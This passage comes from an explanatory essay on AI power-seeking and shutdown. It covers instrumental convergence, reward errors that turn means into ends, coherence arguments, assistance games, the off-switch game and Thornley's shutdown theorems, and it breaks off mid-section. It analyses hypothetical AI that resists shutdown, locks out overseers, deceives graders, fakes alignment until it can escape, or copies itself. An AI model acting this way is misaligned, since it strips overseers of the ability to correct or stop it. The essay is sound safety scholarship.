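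If one branch offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose it, but not certain to. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would even accept some risk of a bad outcome to get there. Survival roughly fits this pattern. If the agent is destroyed, only one lottery remains, and a surviving agent could get about the same one by doing nothing. Tarsney notes that this is an idealisation. For instance, the people who wanted the agent off would react to its refusal even if it then did nothing.

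Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what a random agent is likely to do. The proof compares two options, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. With the first option, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. With the second, it can raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

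| Agent's utilities | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favouring one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that finds all but one outcome acceptable prefers options that make the bad outcome less likely, while an agent that finds only one outcome acceptable prefers options that make that outcome more likely. To predict an agent's choice, people would need to know which kind it is.

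Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No situation has a higher expected utility, whatever the agent's goals, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts more about a system with a good chance of dominating the world than about one that shares it with many other powerful actors. The thesis may predict little about the latter, because seeking power would be risky and close off other options.

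One agent's power in this sense also need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings just by suggesting them. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict becomes likely when agents want different things and will not give way.

### What defenders can reply

Carlsmith, whom Tarsney quotes, writes that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". An agent with problematic objectives will therefore generally have an incentive to gain and keep power, other things being equal. This claim concerns agents that are already misaligned, so it does not require most possible goals to be dangerous. In Thorstad's restatement of Carlsmith's argument, the premise on power-seeking requires only that some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways,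 so one such system could satisfy it. The argument then depends more on Carlsmith's next premise, that the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.

Defenders of the argument for concern also have an answer to the bank robbery example. Thorstad refrains from robbing a bank because of valuing things besides money. A planner whose score omits those things has no such restraint, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows that it will sacrifice whatever the score omits when that competes for resources with what the score includes. For such a planner, the argument's second and third premises provide the support that the fourth lacks.

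Thorstad would ask how large the omission is. A system can lead to catastrophe only if it gives far too little weight to people's loss of power, or values some other goal so highly that feasible gains outweigh that loss. Suppose a planner counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 and each product it makes as a gain of 0.001. Disempowerment would raise its score only if it allowed the planner to make more than a million extra products. A planner limited to a small factory would never reach that number, but one that could take over the world's factories would. Weights that are safe in a weak planner can therefore become dangerous in a stronger one, unless the score has a ceiling.

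A participant in the online debate *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* argues that the burden of proof is on the sceptics, because people with goals seek money and collaborators, and nobody needed a mathematical theory of gravity to expect unsupported objects to fall. Everyday experience supports Goal Pursuit, but it gives much less support to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since most people stop seeking money and influence long before they threaten everyone else.

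Tarsney's reply on the defenders' behalf is more persuasive. An even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. Even a weak default tendency to seek power matters if developers cannot be confident before deployment that training has removed it. Tarsney leaves open how hard the tendency will be to remove.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, starts from the conditional form of the thesis, in which certain means become necessary given an end that people impose on a system, a long enough horizon and a particular environment. Fourie therefore advises people to manage instrumental goals as a normal feature of advanced AI rather than as faults that engineers can eliminate. For the traffic planner, this could mean limiting its budget and its authority over roads, however good its score seems.

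### When a means becomes an end

Training can turn a means into a final goal, though both sides of this debate usually assume that a system would pursue power only as a means to something else. Marklund and colleagues' *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent that kept queueing for a show it never entered, because its score reflected only long-run value. A much smaller error in the score is enough to cause the same failure.

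Marklund and colleagues consider a learned score that mixes the two quantities:

r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V,

where r is the true reward (0 at home, −1 in the queue and 20 at the show), V is the long-run value and β is the share of long-run value in the mixture. V measures how much more reward an agent will eventually collect by starting in one state instead of another. With the same 1 in 15 chance of leaving home as before, and a V of 0 for home, the queue has a V of 16.8 and the show 18.9. The table compares staying in the queue with repeating the full cycle of home, queue and show.

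| β | Score per step for staying in the queue | Score per step for the full cycle | Agent's choice | True reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 1.12 | Full cycle | 1.12 |
| 0.12 | 1.13 | 1.24 | Full cycle | 1.12 |
| 0.13 | 1.31 | 1.24 | Queue | −1 |
| 1 | 16.8 | 2.10 | Queue | −1 |

The error does no harm when β is below about 0.126, but just above that threshold the agent earns the worst possible average. At the threshold, the show still scores about sixteen times as high as the queue. But the agent can collect the queue's score at every step, whereas it sees the show only once in 17 steps on average.

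The threshold falls as the show becomes more valuable and harder to reach. If the show is worth 200 and the chance of leaving home is 1 in 150, a β of 1.2% is enough. If it is worth 2,000 and the chance is 1 in 1,500, a β of 0.12% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that every positive β is enough in some version of the example. For a β of 1%, the conditions in their proof require a show worth more than 90,000 and a chance below 1 in 300, but these are stricter than necessary. With the same β and a chance of exactly 1 in 300, a show worth slightly over 150 is enough.

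The example is so sensitive to error because the agent cannot visit the rewarding state often but can stay as long as it likes in a state that is useful but unpleasant. If the queue moved people on after one step, the same error would be harmless. Marklund and colleagues find both features in an earlier experiment by other researchers on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder to fetch a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns points each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist scores highest by repeating the first exercise forever.

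An agent can also learn to treat a means as an end when the reward is correct. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with many keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as developers train systems on a wider range of situations, which seems reasonable for the key example. In the three-state example, however, the score itself is wrong, so a system trained on more data of the same kind would only learn the wrong score more precisely.

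People choose money, information and influence largely as means to other things. If a reward model learned from these choices and scored influence as valuable in itself, a system trained on it could seek influence without working out what influence was useful for, and could keep seeking it after it stopped being useful. This route to power-seeking does not rely on random goals. It is only an extrapolation from Marklund and colleagues' result, which does not show that reward models make this particular mistake.

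Marklund and colleagues describe how confusing means with ends could lead a system to avoid shutdown. If people want an agent to shut itself down, a score that makes this mistake will credit the agent for useful steps towards shutdown. The agent can earn no more credit once it has shut down, so its best policy may be to keep preparing to shut down and never finish. Designers who noticed this could credit each step only once. But fixing one case may leave the system with another means to pursue, as Marklund and colleagues say of their therapist example.

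## Whether capable AI must rank outcomes alone

The theorems on proxies and power mostly describe an agent that picks whatever leads to the best-scoring outcome. By contrast, a person may refuse to lie to get a promotion, even if the lie would work. If an AI system could be both highly capable and restrained in this way, the theorems would be less useful for predicting what it would do. The best-known argument that an AI system could not be both starts with how inconsistent preferences waste an agent's resources.

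### The trader who pays to go in circles

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Just before getting a mushroom slice, this person pays a penny to have pineapple instead. They then swap for free to onion, and again for free back to mushroom. They end up with the mushroom slice they would have had anyway and a penny less. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, because taking the mushroom slice at the start would have been strictly better.

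An agent can also lose goods by trading at inconsistent rates. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, and finishes with five apples and an orange. To rule out such losses, an agent must trade as if each good had a consistent relative value. When results are uncertain, it must also weight those values by something that behaves like a probability. Such an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility. A very capable system would presumably not throw away things it wants, so people could expect it to look like a maximiser.

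*There are no coherence theorems* objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard utility theorem does not mention losses. The theorem shows that any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser. Showing that an agent loses out by violating an axiom takes a separate argument, such as the one against circular preferences in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

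Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a more basic objection in 2018. Even if the arguments succeed, they rule out no behaviour at all. Let h be a complete history of what a system observes and does, and define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the system would in fact take, and 0 otherwise.

Every system maximises its own U, a utility function that gives the system's actual behaviour the top score and any other behaviour 0. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. It satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory but has no reason to protect itself, and a single pause would reduce its score under U to 0. Suppose instead that a robot maximised its number of twitches. If its motor lasted for 1,000 twitches and a pause for oiling would allow 1,000 more, it would pause, and it would also have a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

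*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also disagrees with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, though her title claims only a force toward such behavior. That force could come from training, since developers grade systems on results and a system that goes in circles gets worse results. If so, the conclusion depends on how developers train AI, an empirical question that no theorem about preferences can settle.

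The pressure toward consistent preferences may also be weak. Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that charm and energy seem to contribute far more to success than immunity to circular trades. For example, someone who wants to succeed would gain more from a public speaking class than from making their preferences fully consistent.

### Preferences about what happens along the way

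Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, points out in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) that the pizza story assumes the customer cares which pizza they end up with. A customer who has no interest in pizza and simply enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen would get cheap entertainment from the same trades. Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from all other kinds. An agent with only the first kind judges a plan by the state of the world after the plan is finished, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens while the agent carries out the plan.

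Not every theorem depends on this distinction. Marklund and colleagues let an outcome be a complete record of events, so their minimum number of bits applies equally to a planner that scores whole histories. The distinction matters more for instrumental convergence, but scoring histories doesn't by itself make a planner safe. A commenter on Byrnes's essay recalls Turner finding that preferences over whole histories lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. The earlier hub example shows why. Suppose an agent past the hub can move freely among A, B and C for ten steps. It has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible histories, compared with one if it shuts down. If every history gets an independent random score, shutdown has a 1 in 59,050 chance of scoring highest.

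Safety therefore requires particular preferences about how things happen. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent with a rule against lying. The agent checks whether each action involves lying, rather than trying to minimise the total number of lies. It will refuse to lie today even if it predicts that refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. Its ranking is consistent at any one moment but changes from day to day, because each day it ranks options by whether they involve lying that day. Carlsmith sees nothing in the coherence theorems that rules this out, since they do not refer to time.

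### A planner that also scores human control

Byrnes sketches a planner that scores each plan on how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". The planner combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks the plan with the best combined score.

The word "remain" is essential. A planner could satisfy "the humans will ultimately wind up in control" by taking power from people and returning it much later. For the city's traffic planner, the scores out of 10 might be:

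| Plan | Traffic | Council in control throughout | Council in control at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add bus lanes | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Close the ramps and lock the council out for a year | 9 | 1 | 10 |

If the planner averages traffic with control throughout, the bus lanes score 8 and the lockout scores 5. If it uses control at the end instead, the lockout scores 9.5 and the bus lanes still score 8.

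The design also gives the planner a reason to keep its second score. A plan to delete that score, or to build a successor without it, would rate poorly on human control. Byrnes concedes that the planner might still do either by accident. He also leaves open how the planner would learn the concept of control and what it would do in strange situations where the concept breaks down.

Commenters complained that the sketch is too vague to test. One asked for a toy environment with "the humans remain in control" written in mathematics, and argued that MIRI had tried harder and more concretely without success. Byrnes replied that nobody can write down the concept of going to a football game either, yet people recognise it and plan around it. He said he was rebutting the claim that this line of research is doomed, not presenting a finished plan. That is a fair defence, but it means the sketch is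 not evidence that such a planner would be safe. Another commenter noted that some earlier formal work on shutdown had used scores over histories, so moving beyond final states had not by itself solved the problem.

The weights are another difficulty. Suppose the traffic planner finds a third plan that closes the ramps, leaves the council's override working, and sends the council more reports than it can read. If this plan scores 9 for traffic and 8 for control, it averages 8.5 and beats the bus lanes. Carlsmith calls this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour, in which a planner that cannot take one route finds a similar one that the restriction doesn't cover.

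Giving control more than 60% of the weight would put the bus lanes back in first place. But if traffic scores had no ceiling and a more capable planner found a version that scored 90, control would need about 98% of the weight. The planner would then give up 42 points of traffic to avoid losing one point of control, and the council might find it useless. Carlsmith expects that designers will have to strike a balance, because too little weight on control would fail to restrain the system and too much would make it overly cautious.

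Another objection is that control depends on what would happen if people chose differently. An AI system whose goal is for the off switch to work whenever someone presses it can meet that goal by making sure nobody presses it. A commenter concluded that the score should cover both what actually happens and what the system would do if people wanted something else.

Byrnes accepts that a planner whose only preference is for more paperclips will make more of them than one that also prefers to keep humans in control. He regards this as a fact about the world, not a flaw in the design. He points out that people have preferences about outcomes and about other things, and they still invented rocket engines.

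### Whether the restraint would last

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that, without new ideas, future brain-like AI will scheme against people and pursue its goals ruthlessly. He still thinks that a superintelligent system could combine preferences about outcomes with other preferences, which he calls "impure consequentialism". He answers three arguments that the other preferences would disappear.

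One argument is that systems that care only about outcomes will outcompete the rest. Byrnes replies that a system that also cares about other things could become powerful enough to prevent rivals from ever appearing. This reply assumes that one system gets far ahead. If several systems remain similarly powerful, the one that accepts the fewest limits may keep its advantage.

The second argument is that a system's preferences about outcomes would come to override its other preferences as it reflected on itself. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, because an agent optimises when it wants to, rather than being driven to by an outside force. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend applies their full intelligence to being one and doesn't look for loopholes.

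A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* disagreed, arguing that an agent with a rule against committing murder itself has no need to give its successor the same rule, whereas an agent that wants more people to be alive will want its successor to want that too. The commenter compared such rules to disgust at picking up insects, since people who feel it are happy to have someone else do it. Byrnes answered that an agent can prefer that the world continuously keep some property, such as people holding power, and that this preference would extend to successors. This answer works better for human control than for rules about an agent's own conduct.

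The third argument, which Byrnes takes most seriously, is that training selects systems that score well, and the best scorers may be those that explicitly pursue the score. He considers this a real danger with what he calls behaviourist rewards, which depend only on what a system visibly does and brings about. He thinks human brains develop compassion through a different kind of reward, but nobody yet knows how to write such a reward function for a machine.

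### What reward leaves behind

Turner doubts that systems trained on reward will aim at reward. If he is right, the argument from training is weaker. *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of a trainer who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that came before it, such as recognising trash and reaching for it, so the robot can learn what the button does without making button presses its goal.

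Turner also rejects the inference that selecting for reward produces agents that want reward. If the robot's target is always the only red object in the room, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the target. Evolution similarly selected for reproduction, but people still use contraception.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly from reward. Turner had not yet analysed what changes when the system starts as a trained language model.

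This doubt gives little reason to think that trained systems will not rank outcomes. In Turner's account, an intelligent robot doesn't press the button because it predicts that doing so would change its values and stop it from putting trash away. It therefore compares futures and protects its current goal. The essay quotes Quintin Pope's remark that such an AI would probably want control of the button to prevent unwelcome changes to its values. The AI would then be seeking power to protect a goal that nobody chose.

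Turner's second reason for doubt is that developers need not build agents that search for the plan some grader, either a person or a model of one, will rate highest. Many proposals use this design, but such an agent benefits from every mistake the grader makes, which is how Armstrong's marketing worlds get chosen. A robot whose goal is a clean room instead uses its own evaluations to find plans that clean the room, and it gains nothing by choosing a plan it has overrated.

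This removes the motive for deceiving the grader but not the optimizer's curse. However, the robot has a reason to correct for the curse, unlike an agent that seeks only high ratings.

### Goals that end with the task

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* grants that future systems will have goals, but doubts that they will have the kind that takeover stories need. The essay compares such systems to a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it. If someone moves the rat back to six steps away, it will probably walk six steps. Saying that the rat has a goal is useful because it predicts what the rat will do in the new setting. Language-model agents also adapt to obstacles while they pursue what a user has asked for.

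Takeover stories require more than this, namely a preference that stays the same from one task to the next and concerns the world after the task is over. The essay calls the claim that training will produce planners with such preferences by default Consequentialist Planning. It contrasts two statements about training episodes e and outcomes O:

- For every e there is some O that the system pursues in e.
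- There is some O that the system pursues in every e.

The first statement follows from competence. A system may work to get one user to a meeting next Thursday and to answer another user's research question. The second statement does not follow from the first. The essay applies this point to two well-known stories that both assume the second statement. In one, a system pretends to share its developers' aims until it can escape their control. In the other, a system seizes power to secure its reward.

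Some theorists add a counting argument that far more goals would lead a system to fake good behaviour than to behave well sincerely. The essay answers with a parody by Pope. An image generator could draw any of countless llamas in its early layers and erase it before producing the requested picture, but the number of possible llamas is no reason to think that it draws one.

This is a strong objection to treating lasting goals as the default, but a goal limited to one task can also be dangerous. A commenter on the essay argued that a system capable of hacking can control how long an episode lasts, and that a single unfortunate prompt could start an agent that keeps giving copies of itself the same instructions. The essayist agreed that long enough training episodes increase the risk.

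Carlsmith adds that developers will want some systems to pursue results over months or years, because such systems are useful. But he sees no strong commercial reason to build one that cares about the whole future, and a system might pursue long-term results only because its instructions call for them. Its other motivations would then need to be strong enough to make it reject harmful ways of getting those results.

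### What each side expects to see

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, sides largely with the sceptics in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He argues that the case for inevitable takeover assumes a model that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically much more complex. On this view, a coding agent might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a program but have no inclination to do it, because training has shaped it to write code. Amodei still considers power-seeking a real risk in a more moderate form.

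Critics answer that AI systems will need to search for whatever works to do the most ambitious tasks, and that today's models are harmless partly because they are weak. Even if one company builds a restrained system, another could build a stronger one without the restraint.

Byrnes explains why current models may be a poor guide to future ones. Language models get most of their ability from pretraining, in which they learn to predict text written mostly by people and pick up human habits. Byrnes guesses that a model's chance of producing a difficult proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. On these made-up figures, pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 doublings in the model's chance of success, or 95%. Byrnes expects ruthlessness to grow as the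 last stage expands, because that stage rewards success by any means. He thinks better-designed tasks would help but doubts they would remove the effect entirely.

The two views lead to different expectations:

| Situation | If habits and instructions dominate | If pursuit of outcomes dominates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers train a model much more on long tasks | It keeps its restraint if the tasks do not reward cheating | It loses restraint even on well-designed tasks |
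| A model works on unrelated tasks | Its aims change with the instructions | The same aim keeps reappearing |
| A rule blocks the most effective method | It asks for help or accepts a worse result | It finds a similar method that the rule does not cover |
| An agent sets up another agent | It passes on its own restrictions | It leaves out restrictions that get in the way |

The first row offers the best test, because researchers can give copies of one model different amounts of long-task training and compare them. For the second row, they can measure whether a language model's preferences stay the same across contexts. Good behaviour alone is weaker evidence because, as Byrnes notes, a model that is reliably nice looks the same to its trainers as one that is nice only until it has an opportunity. Bad behaviour can also be ambiguous, since a model that cheats on a test may have learned a narrow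 habit from badly designed tasks rather than a goal. To find out which it learned, researchers would have to change the situation so that the trick no longer works and see whether the model finds a new one.

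## Formal models of planners that defer to people

Byrnes's planner would leave people in charge because its score counts human control directly. Other researchers have looked for other ways to make a planner accept correction. Some make the planner unsure what people want, so that it gains by asking them. Others change its preferences so that it gains nothing by avoiding shutdown.

### Assistance games

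In an assistance game, a person and a planner act in the same world and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The planner starts with a probability for each goal the person might have and updates these probabilities as it watches what the person does. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, the designers had to supply each new proxy. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea of assistance games to Alan Fern and colleagues in 2014 and to Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley in 2016, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

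To learn from what someone does, the planner has to know how that person chooses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the planner's update depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if their goal had been different. If residents complain only about road closures that harm them, a traffic planner can conclude from one complaint that the latest closure is harmful, but it learns nothing about that closure if they complain about every one.

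Early assistance games had at most around ten reward parameters. *AssistanceZero* uses an environment modelled on Minecraft, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let both players learn near-optimal behaviour over repeated rounds. Researchers have separately used a much smaller game to study whether such a planner would accept shutdown.

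### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that is designed to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain how good a particular action would be for them. It can act at once, without consulting the person. It can propose the action and wait, so that the person can veto it by pressing the off switch. Or it can switch itself off, which has a utility of 0.

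Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7. If the person always judges correctly, they allow the action when it is good and veto it when it is bad, so waiting for their decision is worth 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly better if the person is rational and the planner thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage shrinks but remains when the planner is very confident. If the action is good with probability 0.999, waiting is worth 9.99 and acting at once is worth 9.97.

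Waiting is worthwhile because the veto is evidence about whether the action is good. If lightning switched the planner off half the time, whether the action was good or bad, waiting would be worth only 3.5.

People also make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth

0.9 · 10 · (1 − e) − 0.1 · 20 · e = 9 − 11e,

which exceeds 7 only if e is below about 0.18. The limit depends heavily on the planner's confidence:

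| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Planner waits if e is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −5 | 5 − 15e | 0.33 |
| 0.667 | 0 | 6.7 − 13.3e | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.002 |

In the top row, the planner's alternative to waiting is to switch itself off. It tolerates the most error from the person when it rates acting and switching off as equally good, because its own estimate then gives it no reason to override the person's judgment.

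When a planner is confident that an action is good, most of the expected loss from human error comes from wrongful vetoes. If the planner assigns a probability of 0.9 to the action being good, a human error rate of e lowers the expected value by 11e, of which 9e comes from vetoes of good actions and 2e from approvals of bad ones. If the person errs 5% of the time, a veto raises the probability that the action is bad to 68%, which gives the planner good reason to stop. If the planner instead starts at 0.99, a veto raises that probability only to 16%, and the action still has an expected value of 5.2.

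Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, giving the example of a car that drives an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also consider people who err less when more is at stake, but this helps only a little. Suppose a person wrongly vetoes the +10 action 12% of the time and wrongly approves the −20 action 2% of the time. If the planner assigns a probability of 0.9 to the action being worth +10, waiting for the person's decision is worth 7.9. At 0.99, waiting is worth 8.7, less than the 9.7 from acting.

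Designers could try to keep the planner deferential by making it more doubtful than the evidence warrants, but this also leads to losses. If the true probability is 0.9, the planner believes it is 0.5, and the person errs 40% of the time, the planner will switch itself off and forgo an action worth 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such losses grow when the planner has more actions to choose from.

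### A planner that has learned enough

In an assistance game, the planner keeps learning, so it moves down the table. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the planner will eventually have no reason to defer, and that one able to foresee this may resist shutdown from the start.

In Arbital's example, the planner is pursuing one of three possible utility functions when it sees its programmers approach the shutdown button. It infers that this function is wrong and that one of the other two must be right. Suppose each of those is equally likely and offers at most 10. The planner has several options:

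| Option | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Compromise between the two functions | 5 |
| Shut down and let people, who know the right one, pursue it less skilfully | 6 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which is right, then pursue it | 10, minus the cost of finding out |

Without the last option, the planner would shut down. With it, shutdown is attractive only if finding out costs more than 4.

The planner defers only because it believes that people's behaviour reflects the right function, so it can learn that function by watching them. If designers made the function impossible to learn, the planner would maximise the average of the remaining functions, exactly as if someone had given it a fixed score.

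The planner's refusal to defer can help or harm people, depending on whether its final beliefs are correct. Suppose it has reached a probability of 0.999 that its action is good, and the person errs 5% of the time. If 0.999 is right, people get 9.97 on average when the planner acts alone and 9.49 when it waits. If the true probability is still 0.9, they get 7 when it acts alone and 8.45 when it waits. They also have trouble correcting it, because it treats their vetoes as mistakes.

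Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Yudkowsky debated the problem in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell answered that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself an action, so unless the planner is sure this action is harmless, it should propose it and let people refuse. He added that the planner becomes certain of a terrible goal only if its prior, the probabilities it starts with, gives every other goal a probability of zero. Even if the prior excluded people's true utility function, it might include one so close that maximising it would give them 99.9% of what they could have had. That would probably be far better than they could manage unaided.

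Yudkowsky replied that a planner stops asking once it no longer expects worthwhile evidence, even if it is still uncertain. In his view, every learning rule that anyone can now state would leave a planner far from human values. With a perfect rule, the planner would do the right thing, but people still could not stop it or edit the rule.

Russell's first answer relies on the off-switch theorem, which requires a person who seldom errs. The 99.9% figure measures how close a function is to true utility by the result of maximising it, which designers need to know but cannot easily test. Cross and colleagues' catastrophic scores were also very close to true utility by other measures. But Russell is right that the problem is the planner's prior. If the prior is good enough, people lose control without losing much else. Yudkowsky wants people to keep control because nobody can be sure that the prior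 is good enough.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by allowing that people's answers may be misleading. For example, a digital assistant might be considering an expensive hotel for its user, and think the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking a user who never errs has an expected value of 40.5. If the answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant should book without asking. People could mislead it by lying, deceiving themselves or mumbling.

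Neth points out that deferring is more than learning, because a planner that defers has to obey the answer. The off-switch result therefore doesn't follow directly from Good's theorem that free information never hurts, though it seems to. If the planner could decide for itself after hearing the answer, it would always be willing to hear it, but it might then ignore it. In the hotel example, if answers were misleading 2% of the time, the assistant would book whatever the user said.

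A planner might also not want the information. Some decision rules give extra weight to the worst case, and an agent that follows one may refuse free evidence because it could be misleading. Good's theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic planner could not be certain of this, and any doubt means that it should decline to learn in some situations.

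Defenders can reply that a planner should sometimes overrule people who make mistakes, as in the example of the toddler's car. Neth agrees that this is rational for the planner, but answers that it looks good to an outside observer only if the planner's prior is reasonable. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, and specifying the right prior may be just as hard. Neth's argument shows that planners are not guaranteed to always defer, but it does not show how often they would refuse. Neth doubts that refusals would be extremely rare, since people send misleading signals all the time.

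*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic objection that people may have no utility function for a planner to learn. If some of their values are incommensurable, a planner that is unsure which function they have has the wrong kind of uncertainty. Newer models relax the assumption that people have such a function. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the person's preferences as messages that the planner learns from, and allows for limited rationality and for options the person cannot compare. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown instructions as a special case of an assistance game.

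### Corrigibility and indifference

In 2015 Nate Soares of MIRI and colleagues, including Armstrong and Yudkowsky, set out what people should want from a corrigible system. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four criteria. The system should:

- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
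- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

Armstrong's indifference method is meant to meet the first criterion without teaching the planner anything about human values. It adds a correcting term to the planner's utility function so that the planner's expected utility is the same whether or not someone presses the button. Suppose the planner's expected utility is 100 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. The method adds 100 to the utility of shutdown. If disabling the button lowers utility by 1, the planner has no reason to disable it.

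The planner also has no reason to keep the button working. If the button breaks and repairing it would lower the planner's utility by 1, the planner will leave it broken, which fails the third criterion. If it builds a successor and including a button would lower its utility, it will leave the button out, which fails the fourth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the 2015 work as producing a robot that is, at best, indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. A planner in an assistance game does better because it values the information a working switch provides.

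### Thornley's three theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) addresses the narrower task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that show why this is hard.

According to the First Theorem, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause a press. The main conditions are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of the outcomes it likes, and does not mind tampering with the button in itself.

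The Second Theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have one of these preferences. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between a short run with 4 facts and a long run with 4, it must prefer a long run with 5 to that short run. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. Of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, the agent must have a preference in at least 30.

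The Third Theorem states that, under certain conditions, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control whether its shutdown button is pressed. For example, a useful agent should be willing to forgo discovering 50 facts now in order to discover 101 at the next step. Under the theorem's conditions, that agent would also forgo the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

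These theorems leave room for a solution, because designers can look for an agent that violates one of the conditions. For example, they could train it to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts they could know whether the dislike was strong and general enough. An agent punished for blocking access to the button might still make threats, build a decoy or copy itself elsewhere. Designers could also make the agent impatient, but that would make it less useful.

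Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Such a request changes what the agent believes about the consequences of continuing. In the off-switch example where the action has a 0.99 probability of being good, a veto from someone who errs 1% of the time lowers that probability to 50%. Acting is then worth −5, so the planner prefers to stop. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also prefer not to tamper with the button after a request, so it would violate one of the theorem's conditions.

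Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only if we also assume that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that doesn't always obey but won't eat its owner. This is a fair limit on what the theorem proves, but it is less useful to a designer, who wants the button to work in exactly the cases where the agent has turned out confused or unconcerned.

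### Preferences that ignore how long the agent runs

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness, the condition that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. Between a short run and a long one it would have a preference gap, which differs from indifference in that a small improvement to one option may not be enough to make the agent prefer it. For example, someone who cannot choose between two careers will usually still be unable to choose if one of them pays slightly more.

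Suppose the fact-discovering agent can spend some of its time disabling the button:

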